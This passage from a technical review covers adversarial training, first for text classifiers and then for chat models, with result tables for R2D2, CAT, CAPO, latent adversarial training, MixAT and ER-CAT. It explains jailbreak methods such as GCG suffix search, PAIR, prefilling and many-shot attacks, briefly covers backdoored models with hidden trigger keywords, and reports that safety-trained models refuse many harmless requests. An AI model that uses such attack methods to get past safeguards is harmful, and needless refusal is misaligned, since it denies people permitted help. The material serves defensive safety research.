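| Ordinary, with a low temperature in use | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Ordinary, normalized | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| DDi-AT (normalized) | 56.5 | 18.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| PGD on embeddings | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| PGD on embeddings, normalized | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 |
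| FreeLB | 19.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 24.4 |

DDi-AT, a method from image classification, finds several harmful perturbations for each batch and combines their gradients into the update that should reduce the worst-case loss fastest. In this experiment it appeared to triple robust accuracy under TextFooler, but calibration removed nearly all of the gain. When Raina and colleagues trained a model with DDi-AT but without normalizing the update (dividing it by its length), average confidence on clean text fell from 99.97% to 97.0%. Normalization probably causes overconfidence because the updates no longer shrink as the loss approaches zero, so the logits keep growing. FreeLB instead normalizes the gradient for the perturbation, which does not have this effect.

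Some of DDi-AT's gain was real when it searched for perturbations for seven steps instead of three. Calibration lowered its accuracy under PWWS from 40.1% to 31.2%, still well above the 20.4% for ordinary training.

The hull method of Dong and colleagues also lost its apparent gain when trained with normalized gradients, falling from 54.3% to 15.1% under TextFooler. (The calibrated results match those for the version without normalization to two decimal places under all four attacks, so one set may be a copy of the other.)

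PGD and FreeLB without normalization kept their gains after calibration, but those gains were only about two points under TextFooler and four to six under PWWS. The calibration results are therefore no reason to dismiss ordinary embedding-space training, though Raina and colleagues did not test FreeLB++, whose reported gains are much larger.

Overconfidence may still hinder an attacker who sees only rounded probabilities and so cannot recover the logits. Raina and colleagues took TextFooler's successful attacks on the ordinary model and tried them on the DDi-AT model, which classified 52.5% of the texts correctly, only slightly below the 56.5% under a direct attack without calibration. But anyone with access to the logits can still find the model's weaknesses.

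They also used temperature during training to produce a gain that remains after calibration. Training at a temperature of 200 makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the model has to push its logits further apart to reduce the loss. After calibration, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. On a dataset of tweets labelled by emotion, the same approach at a temperature of 20 raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.8% to 6.4%.

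### A checklist for a robust-accuracy figure

A robust accuracy is hard to interpret without four pieces of information:

- **The attacker's constraints.** These include the source of the replacement words, the share of words the attacker may change, and the minimum similarity to the original text. People should also have checked a sample of the successful attacks for changed labels. For typo defences, the rules on which letters the attacker may edit matter just as much.
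- **The query budget.** A low limit favours the defence, especially against genetic and particle swarm searches. The figure should come with the limit and the average number of queries used.
- **An adaptive attack.** The attacker should search against the complete defended system and take account of how it works. Hauser and colleagues reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG News to 3.9% by retraining BERT on random replacements and then combining its predictions for eight randomly altered copies of each text. But the attack searched against the retrained BERT alone, without the random copies. They acknowledge that a real attacker would face both parts together and leave that test to future work.
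- **Calibration.** The attack should run again on rescaled logits. If robust accuracy then falls sharply, the earlier figure mostly measured how well the model hid its weaknesses.

The 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues measured FreeLB++'s accuracy on AG News under TextFooler at 51.5%, a result that meets some of these conditions. The benchmark limits changed words, candidates and queries, but it keeps TextFooler's own minimum text similarity, which Morris and colleagues found too loose to preserve meaning. TextFooler predates FreeLB++, so it is not an adaptive attack on that defence, and the benchmark appeared three years before the calibration test. The figure is good evidence that FreeLB++ resists TextFooler better than the other defences compared under the same rules, but it doesn't establish that the model would correctly classify half of all validly altered news items.

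## Token search inside the training of large language models, 2023–2025

The classifiers in the earlier sections had to give the same label to a text and to a reworded version of it. A chat model should instead withhold harmful information, such as instructions for counterfeiting money, however the user words the request and whatever other text surrounds it. From 2023, researchers tried to train models to do this by attacking them with text searches that took far more computation than TextFooler.

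### From a stable label to a safe output

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) distinguish adversarial training for chat models from adversarial training for classifiers. An attacker targeting a classifier starts from a given text and may make only small changes that preserve its meaning, while one targeting a chat model may write any input. Adversarial training makes a classifier's predictions smoother around the training texts, whereas for a chat model it restricts the possible outputs. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) call the first aim label invariance and the second output safety. They treat a prompt mainly as a trigger for a harmful response, so the attack need not preserve its meaning.

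A model should refuse a counterfeiting request even after an attacker appends 20 meaningless tokens, so there is usually little question of whether the altered text still deserves its original label. But someone has to judge whether a long, free-form answer is harmful. Mazeika and colleagues trained a classifier for this, and it agreed with human judgements on 93.2% of a validation set. Earlier papers had often searched the answer for set phrases. With that method, changing only the number of tokens the model generated could alter the attack success rate by up to 30%, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

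In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) propose a new kind of limit on the attacker, based on computation and measured in runs of the model. They point out that nobody checks a chat model's inputs by eye, so an attacker gains little by making changes inconspicuous. The model's context window limits the length of an attack, but it is usually too large to matter.

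### Greedy coordinate gradient search

An attacker who appends 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can choose from $32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{90}$, suffixes. By comparison, Jia and colleagues' rules permit $10^{31}$ versions of the median IMDB review. The search methods available in mid-2023 were too weak for such a large space. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) reports that the best text attacks of the time failed in tests where an adversarial input was guaranteed to exist.

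Later that year, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG) in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. For a harmful request $x$, it looks for a suffix $s$ that minimizes

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x \oplus s)$$

where $y$ is the opening of a compliant answer and $\oplus$ joins two texts. Like HotFlip, GCG uses a gradient to estimate the effect of each possible token replacement. It then runs the model on a random selection of the promising ones, keeps the best, and repeats.

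Jain and colleagues used 513,000 model evaluations across two models, the same number as Zou and colleagues, or 513 per model at each of 500 search steps. They estimated that this was five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in computer vision require. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to generate one attack on a model with seven billion parameters. At that speed, generating one attack for each of 1,000 harmful requests would take two weeks on the same processor.

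### A first attempt without the search

Jain and colleagues concluded that training on freshly optimized attacks was computationally infeasible, so they instead used harmful prompts that people had written to provoke a language model. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA, a 2023 Meta model, on ordinary instructions, but 20% of the time they drew a harmful prompt paired with a refusal. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality.

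| Fine-tuning | Complied, no attack | Complied, GCG suffix | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Harmful prompts mixed in afterwards | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The mixture hardly taught the model to refuse plain requests, so the experiment is weak evidence about what training on real GCG suffixes would achieve. In one other variant, training on harmful prompts alone soon made the model refuse everything. In another, adding gradient ascent on the harmful answers, to make them less probable, made the model respond to most prompts by repeating "cannot", "harm" or a single token.

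Defences outside the model did better. GCG suffixes are gibberish, so a filter that rejected improbable text blocked practically all of them, but it also blocked about one in ten harmless instructions. Jain and colleagues left open whether a good approximation to the full search could make adversarial training work.

### R2D2: keeping the attacks between updates

Mazeika and colleagues proposed such an approximation, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). It doesn't start a new search for every batch. Instead it keeps a pool of 180 partly optimized attacks and continues improving them as the model changes. Each attack consists of a prompt and a target string, the beginning of a harmful answer. The algorithm repeats these steps for 500 updates of the model:

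1. Draw eight attacks from the pool at random.
2. Improve each prompt with five GCG steps against the current model, and store the result in the pool.
3. Update the model on the eight prompts and on a batch of ordinary conversations.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a random 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The update in step 3 combines the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the conversations with two losses on the attacks:

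$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the attack prompt, $t$ its target string and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ a fixed refusal. The away loss is 2.30 when the model gives the target a probability of 0.9, but only 0.11 at a probability of 0.1, so it has little effect once the harmful answer is unlikely. Jain and colleagues tried gradient ascent, whose loss has no lower bound because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. This may be why their models broke down.

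Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write R2D2's objective as a min-max problem like the one for images. The outer minimization uses the losses above, and the inner search looks for

$$\hat{x}^{*} = \arg\max_{\hat{x} \in \mathcal{B}(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid \hat{x})$$

where $\mathcal{B}(x,y)$ is the set of prompts the attack can reach. For images, the inner and outer problems share one loss. Here the search only raises the probability of one harmful answer, and it can miss prompts that lead to a harmful answer with a different beginning.

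R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 processor-hours. Running a complete 20-minute attack for each of the 4,000 draws from the pool would have taken about 1,330 processor-hours. R2D2 took less time because its searches were much shorter, averaging about 55 GCG steps before a reset at these settings, compared with 500 in the attacks Jain and colleagues ran.

### Strong against GCG, weak against rewritten requests

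Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the openly available Mistral 7B. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, which uses the same base model but was not trained to avoid harmful output, and with Llama 2-Chat 7B, which Meta had trained for safety. The table shows attack success rates (%) on the benchmark's test requests. In the last three rows, a language model writes the attack prompts.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 | Llama 2-Chat |
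|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 67.8 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| GCG | 69.4 | 6.3 | 31.9 |
| AutoPrompt (a similar token search) | 59.7 | 5.0 | 16.6 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.5 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| AutoDAN (genetic search from such jailbreaks) | 75.6 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 63.7 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| PAIR | 59.1 | 47.8 | 9.4 |
| TAP | 67.8 | 61.9 | 9.1 |

These rates are from early 2024 and don't describe current models, but they show how far the protection extended. Zephyr complied with two-thirds of the requests without any attack, so much of R2D2's improvement over it comes from learning to refuse at all. Llama 2-Chat is a more informative baseline for GCG, which succeeded four-fifths less often against R2D2. Against TAP, R2D2 did only six percentage points better than Zephyr and far worse than Llama 2-Chat. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that general protection may require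 training against several dissimilar attacks.

R2D2 also complies less often with GCG prompts than with plain requests, even though the attack is meant to increase compliance. The gap is widest for requests that refer to an accompanying passage of text. Over the whole benchmark, the model complied with 48% of these when they were plain and 21% when GCG had added a suffix. It may have learned to treat a meaningless suffix as a reason to refuse. An attacker can leave the suffix off, so the 6.3% figure overstates the model's safety.

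It is uncertain how much R2D2 training reduces helpfulness. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Mazeika and colleagues call Zephyr the natural comparison but did not use it for this test. Tests like MT-Bench are also a poor measure of over-refusal.

HarmBench found no correlation between robustness and size within six families of models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. GCG succeeded on 31.9%, 30.3% and 39.1% of requests to the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. Differences between families were much larger, which suggests that training data and methods are the main influence on robustness. The comparison used models as their developers had released them, so it doesn't show whether R2D2 would work better on a larger model.

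### Short suffixes in training, long ones in the attack

An attacker can also append a longer suffix than those used in training. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but they take more time and memory to generate. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that the length of the training suffixes needs to grow only with the square root of the length of the attacker's.

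Their proof concerns a one-layer transformer with simplified, linear attention. It reads $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, in which every $y_i$ is the same linear function of $x_i$, and predicts $y$ for a new $x$. The attacker appends $M$ more pairs and may shift each $x$ in them by a limited distance. If training uses $M_{\text{train}}$ such pairs and the attacker uses $M_{\text{test}}$, the proof gives an upper limit on the expected squared error. Part of this limit depends on neither number. The rest is at most proportional to

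$$\left(\frac{N\,M_{\text{test}}}{M_{\text{train}}^{2}}\right)^{2}$$

This second part stays the same as long as $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ does. If training on 10 tokens were enough against 30, training on 20 would be enough against 120.

The squared fraction contains $M_{\text{train}}^4$ because training shrinks the model's weights. When the attack dominates training, the weights become roughly proportional to $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, and the squared error contains the square of those weights. The attack's contribution to the squared error also grows with $M_{\text{test}}^2$.

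The proof does not show that the trained model still predicts well, because the full bound includes a constant term four times as large as the expected error of a model that always outputs zero. The proof also applies to chatbots only by analogy, since a real attacker chooses tokens to get a particular harmful answer, while the attacker in the proof shifts vectors to cause a large error.

Fu and colleagues therefore tested the idea on five chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each model against GCG with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. For this they used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. They then attacked the models on 100 harmful requests, using suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered GCG's success rate by at least 30% at every attack length.

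Across the 48 combinations of lengths, GCG's success rate had a correlation above 0.7 with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ for every model. This supports the claim that training on short suffixes helps against long ones, but it is weaker evidence for the square root, because any ratio that rises with the attacker's length and falls with the training length would probably correlate too. The correlation was less consistent for suffix attacks the models had not trained on. On Llama 3, for example, BEAST and GCQ showed no significant correlation, although their success rates stayed at or below 50%.

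Longer suffixes in training did little against PAIR, which appends no suffix. Its success rates, in per cent, were:

| Suffix length in training | None | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 26 |

Training on the shortest suffixes gave most of the benefit, and lengthening them had no clear further effect. Training on any optimized suffix may teach a model to refuse more readily, while training on longer ones mainly prepares it for attacks with longer suffixes. Longer training suffixes did help against DeepInception, another attack without a suffix. Its success rate on Vicuna fell from 76% to 39% after training on five-token suffixes and to zero after training on 20-token suffixes.

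All the models became less helpful, though their answers still won about half or more of comparisons with answers from Davinci003, a 2022 OpenAI model that was a low standard by 2025.

Using shorter suffixes saved a moderate amount of time. Training Vicuna took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. If the time kept rising at the same rate, training directly on 120 tokens would take about 36 hours. Even five-token suffixes took 10.2 hours, so shortening them further could save little. In 2026, Fu and Wang still described the token search as a barrier to wider use. By then, several groups had replaced it with gradient steps on the embeddings.

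## Continuous adversarial training of large language models, 2024–2026

R2D2 spent nearly all its computation searching for tokens. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of a harmful request, then tested whether the trained models also withstood attacks made of real text. FreeLB had trained classifiers in a similar way, but its perturbations only had to make the correct label less likely, whereas these have to make a chat model more likely to give a particular harmful answer.

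### CAT: towards a refusal and away from harm

For a harmful request $x$ with embeddings $E(x)$, let $h$ be a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. The attack looks for

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon \text{ for every token } i}\ \log p_\theta\big(h \mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

Each step moves the perturbation a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. The limit applies to each token separately, whereas FreeLB's applies to the whole text. CAT (continuous adversarial training) then minimizes

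$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,r,h)}\Big[\log p_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta^{*}) - \log p_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta^{*})\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')$$

The first term rewards the refusal and the second penalizes the harmful answer, both under the perturbation. The last term is the ordinary loss on separate utility data, harmless conversations $(x', y')$. Training used seven such conversations for every harmful request. The refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that."

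The second term has no lower bound. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 1% to 0.01% lowers the loss by 4.6, even though the model already refuses. R2D2 used a bounded version, but Xhonneux and colleagues found no model trained with it that was both robust and useful. They kept the unbounded term and usually set a cutoff at a log-probability of −5, or a probability of about 0.7%. Below that cutoff, the term's gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size. (The paper's printed formula reverses the inequality described in its text.) In early experiments, models stopped answering harmless requests when training lowered this term too far.

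The radius $\epsilon$ was 5% of the average embedding length for Mistral 7B and 7.5% for Zephyr 7B. Two embeddings of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 77% of that length apart, so perturbations this small will rarely turn one token into another. A GCG suffix also adds tokens, and changing the existing embeddings can't do that. If CAT protects against such suffixes, it can't be because the model has trained on them.

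### CAPO: a preference loss without utility data

CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimization) uses the same perturbations but needs no harmless conversations. It adapts IPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With $\theta_0$ standing for the original model, it minimizes the average of

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_{\theta_0}(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(h \mid E(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_{\theta_0}(h \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

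(The paper prints a minus sign in front, which would make training increase this error.) At $\beta = 0.25$, the target difference between the two logarithms is 2. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.4. Under attack, the current model gives them 0.1 and 0.6. The difference is −1.10 and the loss is 9.6. The loss reaches zero when the refusal is 3.7 times as probable as the harmful answer under attack, and rises again if training raises that ratio further.

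This target keeps the model close to the original, so Xhonneux and colleagues could leave out the utility data. But every example in the loss is a harmful request, so the loss only indirectly limits changes in how the model answers other requests. The original model receives the request without the perturbation, because perturbing its input made training unstable.

### How much computation it saves

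Xhonneux and colleagues count about 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2, 552,960 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold reduction they highlight is for CAPO relative to R2D2. By the same counts, the reduction for CAT is 708-fold.

The reduction in computing time is probably much smaller in practice. They timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on a single A100. At that speed, the 2,000 updates they counted would take 871 hours, but Mazeika and colleagues reported 128 processor-hours for the whole training. In *MixAT* (2025), Dékány, Balauca and colleagues trained Zephyr with CAT in about 13 processor-hours, a tenth of R2D2's time. That is still a large difference, and it makes CAT practical for a small research group.

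### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues attacked each model with 40 requests from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates and the share of 40 simple harmless requests that each model answered, all in per cent.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
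| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |

(The paper's table labels Zephyr's CAT row "CAPO", and 99% isn't a possible share of 40 requests. The text gives R2D2's rate under PAIR as 40%.)

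Training on perturbed embeddings reduced GCG's success on every model, even though GCG attacks with real tokens. Protection against PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the request, was much less reliable. CAT did not reduce PAIR's success on Phi-3-mini and reduced it only slightly on Mistral. CAPO reduced the success of all three attacks on Phi-3-mini to zero, and a fourth, the simple adaptive attack, also failed. But when the prompt began with 64 examples of compliant answers, the model complied with 17.5% of the requests. The tests used so few requests that a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

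The perturbations were necessary for the gain. The same preference training without them lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by only 2.5 points. A single gradient step worked about as well as ten, lowering the success rate by 62.5 points, but it reduced general ability slightly more.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the continuous attack could be used in place of GCG, which is slower. Their p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this high would have with only four models, and all of the models were versions of Gemma, so the result is weak evidence that the substitution would work for other models.

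### Refusing harmless requests

A model can resist attacks by refusing too much, and common ability tests may not reveal this. Researchers usually run MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, without the chat template, the markers for where a user's message begins and ends. A model that refuses most requests in conversation can therefore still score well. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked the models 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308.

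The wording of the training requests seems to be one cause. HarmBench requests are mostly commands, and R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered a dangerous request when phrased politely.

CAT did much better than R2D2 on the 40 simple requests, but both models refused many requests in XSTest, a harder set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal. Dékány and colleagues found that the original Zephyr answered 98.8% of them, the released CAT version 50.8% and R2D2 33.6%.

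### Perturbing the activations inside the network

A transformer keeps a running vector for every token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) perturbed such internal vectors instead of the embeddings, a method known as latent adversarial training. If $f$ is the part of the network before the perturbation and $g$ the part after it, training minimizes

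$$L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,r\big)$$

Casper and colleagues chose the $\delta$ that raised this loss most. That attack is untargeted because it only has to make the refusal less likely, which a perturbation can do by making the model produce gibberish. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead chose the $\delta$ that lowers $L(g(f(x)+\delta), h)$, so the perturbation has to steer the model towards a specific harmful answer $h$. Untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

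A perturbation to the embeddings passes through every layer of the network, while one at layer 16 directly changes the input to later layers. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that later layers represent more abstract features, so attacking there might reach the mechanism behind a harmful behaviour regardless of which words normally trigger it. They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, with a separate limit for each layer, and only at the token positions of the request. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but they did not examine the mechanism.

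The table gives success rates and MMLU scores for Llama 3 8B, in per cent. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance; here it is combined with GCG.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | Many-shot | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 16.5 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training, no perturbations | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
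| Refusal training, embeddings and activations perturbed | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 61.3 |

Refusal training accounts for most of the improvement against GCG, and the perturbations add the most against PAIR. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of perturbing activations and perturbing embeddings, since the last row uses both. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested embedding perturbations alone on Llama 2, where the combination was the most robust on average. They estimate that, for some attacks, most of the successes counted by the automatic grader may have been false positives, so the true rates could be lower. However, in manual testing they found that the model still complied with a dangerous request disguised as a history question.

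The combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure for Llama 2. It used over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so counting passes again overstates the reduction in compute.

Latent perturbations can also help when nobody knows which text would trigger the harm. Sheshadri and colleagues tested them on five models with backdoors that cause harmful responses when a secret keyword appears in the prompt. For one keyword, the responses' average score from a safety-scoring model rose from −6.95 before training to −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after the same training with latent perturbations. The training never used the keyword. The researchers did not run this test with embedding perturbations, so the advantage may not be specific to the hidden layers.

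### MixAT: perturbing requests that are already attacks

CAT's weakness against rewritten requests suggests starting from a rewritten request. Dékány and colleagues do this with PAP, an attack in which a language model rephrases a request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritten versions, MixAT (mixed adversarial training) uses the perturbation set

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon\,\}$$

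where $x'+\delta$ means that the perturbation applies to the embeddings of $x'$. Half the batches use these inputs, and the other half perturb the plain request, as CAT does. The losses are the same as before.

Training on the two kinds of attack combined works better than alternating between them. Dékány and colleagues also trained a version of each model that alternated between rewritten requests and perturbed plain ones, but never used perturbed rewritings. On Zephyr, at least one of their attacks succeeded for 22.5% of requests with this version, compared with 15.0% with MixAT. On Llama 3 8B, the figures were 37.5% and 25.0%.

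This "at least one" measure counts a request as broken if any of seven tests produces a harmful answer. The tests include the plain request, GCG, PAIR and TAP. The measure is a better guide to safety than an average, because a real attacker can try several methods. The table gives the percentage of 40 HarmBench requests broken and the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests answered.

| Training | Zephyr 7B: broken | Answered | Llama 3 8B: broken | Answered | Qwen2.5 14B: broken | Answered | Qwen2.5 32B: broken | Answered |
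|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.8 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 99.2 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 70.0 | 50.8 | 82.5 | 48.4 | 92.5 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Rewritten requests only | 77.5 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 100 | 92.0 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 40.4 | 7.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5 | 56.4 | 15.0 | 47.6 | 5.0 | 46.8 | – | – |

By this measure, CAT gives little protection, and on Llama 3 it stops attacks on only three more of the 40 requests. MixAT is far more robust on all four models, though its 25% on Llama 3 exceeds the "below 20%" in the paper's summary. The paper's text also gives 12.5% for Zephyr. MixAT leads to more over-refusal, with three of the four models refusing more than half of XSTest's harmless requests. Zephyr is the only model on which it clearly improved on CAT in both robustness and over-refusal.

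As with classifiers, adversarial training makes language models more robust when the attacks are generated against the current model throughout training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the attacks once, against the original model, the share of requests on which an attack succeeded doubled, to 25% on Zephyr and 52.5% on Llama 3.

They also tried latent adversarial training. Attacks broke the Llama 3 model released by Sheshadri and colleagues on 40.0% of requests, but broke a model retrained from that group's public code on 67.5%. On Zephyr, one version of the training lowered accuracy on easy science questions from 81.0% to 31.7%. The method appears hard to tune, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge.

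The success rate of the same attack varies widely between papers. PAIR succeeded on 7.5% of requests to the R2D2 model in these experiments, 60% in Xhonneux and colleagues' table, and 47.8% in HarmBench. Comparisons within one paper are therefore more informative than those across papers.

Training Zephyr with MixAT took four hours on two A100s, compared with six hours and 40 minutes for CAT. MixAT finished sooner because it ran for only 300 steps, compared with 760 for CAT, although each step took about 50% longer. Including GCG attacks in 10% of the training raised the time on a single, newer processor from about two hours to 16, even though each GCG search ran for only 100 steps.

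### A theory of why perturbed embeddings help

Fu and Wang set out to prove that training on perturbed embeddings can protect against changes to the input itself. They use the same simplified transformer as the earlier proof about suffix length, which predicts $y$ for a new $x$ from $N$ example pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and add a trainable embedding matrix $W$ that turns each $x$ into $Wx$. During training, the adversary may move each $Wx_i$ by up to $\epsilon$. During testing, the attacker shifts the last $M$ of the original $x_i$ by up to $\rho$ each. The expected squared error under this attack is at most a constant plus a term proportional to

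$$\frac{\big(1 + M\rho^2/N^2\big)\,\sum_i \sigma_i(W)^4}{\sigma_{\min}(W)^4 + \epsilon^4}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained matrix, the factors by which it stretches its input along perpendicular directions. The radius $\epsilon$ is in the denominator, so training with a larger radius lowers the bound.

Suppose the matrix has singular values of 2 and 0.5. Without the bracket containing $\rho$, the fraction is 15.1 at $\epsilon = 1$ and 1.0 at $\epsilon = 2$. If both singular values were 1.25 instead, the fraction would be 1.4 at $\epsilon = 1$. The bound is therefore lowest for a matrix that stretches all directions about equally.

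The proof makes strong assumptions. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the labels contain no noise, the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, and training starts from weights with several blocks set to zero. Fu and Wang also replace the original problem, which has no convenient solution, with one whose loss is always at least as high.

Even within these assumptions, the bound doesn't establish that a larger radius makes the model safer. Multiplying $W$ and $\epsilon$ by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged because the fourth powers cancel, so embeddings that grow during training can remove the benefit of a larger radius. Miyato and colleagues normalized their embeddings in 2016 to prevent this. If $W$ stays fixed and $\epsilon$ becomes very large, the model's predictions approach zero. The model then resists the attack because its predictions barely depend on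 the examples, which also makes it useless for the task.

The theorem also does not cover the step from vectors to words. Its inputs are real-valued vectors, which the attacker can shift by any small amount, so attacks are continuous in both training and testing. Like the proof about suffix length, the theorem applies to chat models only by analogy, but it suggests a change to the embedding matrix.

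### ER-CAT: evening out the singular values

Fu and Wang tested this suggestion by adding a penalty to the CAT loss:

$$\beta \sum_i \big(\sigma_i(W) - \bar\sigma(W)\big)^2$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value. They call the method embedding-regularized CAT, or ER-CAT. They attacked six models with 100 harmful requests, five times each. The table gives attack success rates and, as a measure of usefulness, how often a model's answers beat those of Davinci003 on AlpacaEval after a correction for length, all in per cent.

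| Model | GCG: CAT | GCG: ER-CAT | PAIR: CAT | PAIR: ER-CAT | Win rate: original | Win rate: CAT | Win rate: ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 12.6 | 16.4 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 76.9 | 36.7 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.4 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 86.0 | 45.7 | 29.7 |
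| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.6 | 16.8 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 18.0 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 64.0 | 41.8 | 40.4 |

On Vicuna, ER-CAT was much more useful than CAT but somewhat less robust. On Llama 2, it was more robust, with almost the same usefulness. On Llama 3.1, it lost 16 points of usefulness and gained only about one point of robustness against each of these attacks. Both methods made most of the models far less helpful, and CAT reduced Mistral's win rate from 91% to 16%.

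The experiment doesn't show that the penalty caused the improvements. ER-CAT also weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT, and the lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. Changing $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect on Vicuna or Qwen, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimizer rescaling gradients. Running plain CAT with a weight of 0.1 would show how much the penalty contributes.

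### WARDEN: more weight on the hardest examples

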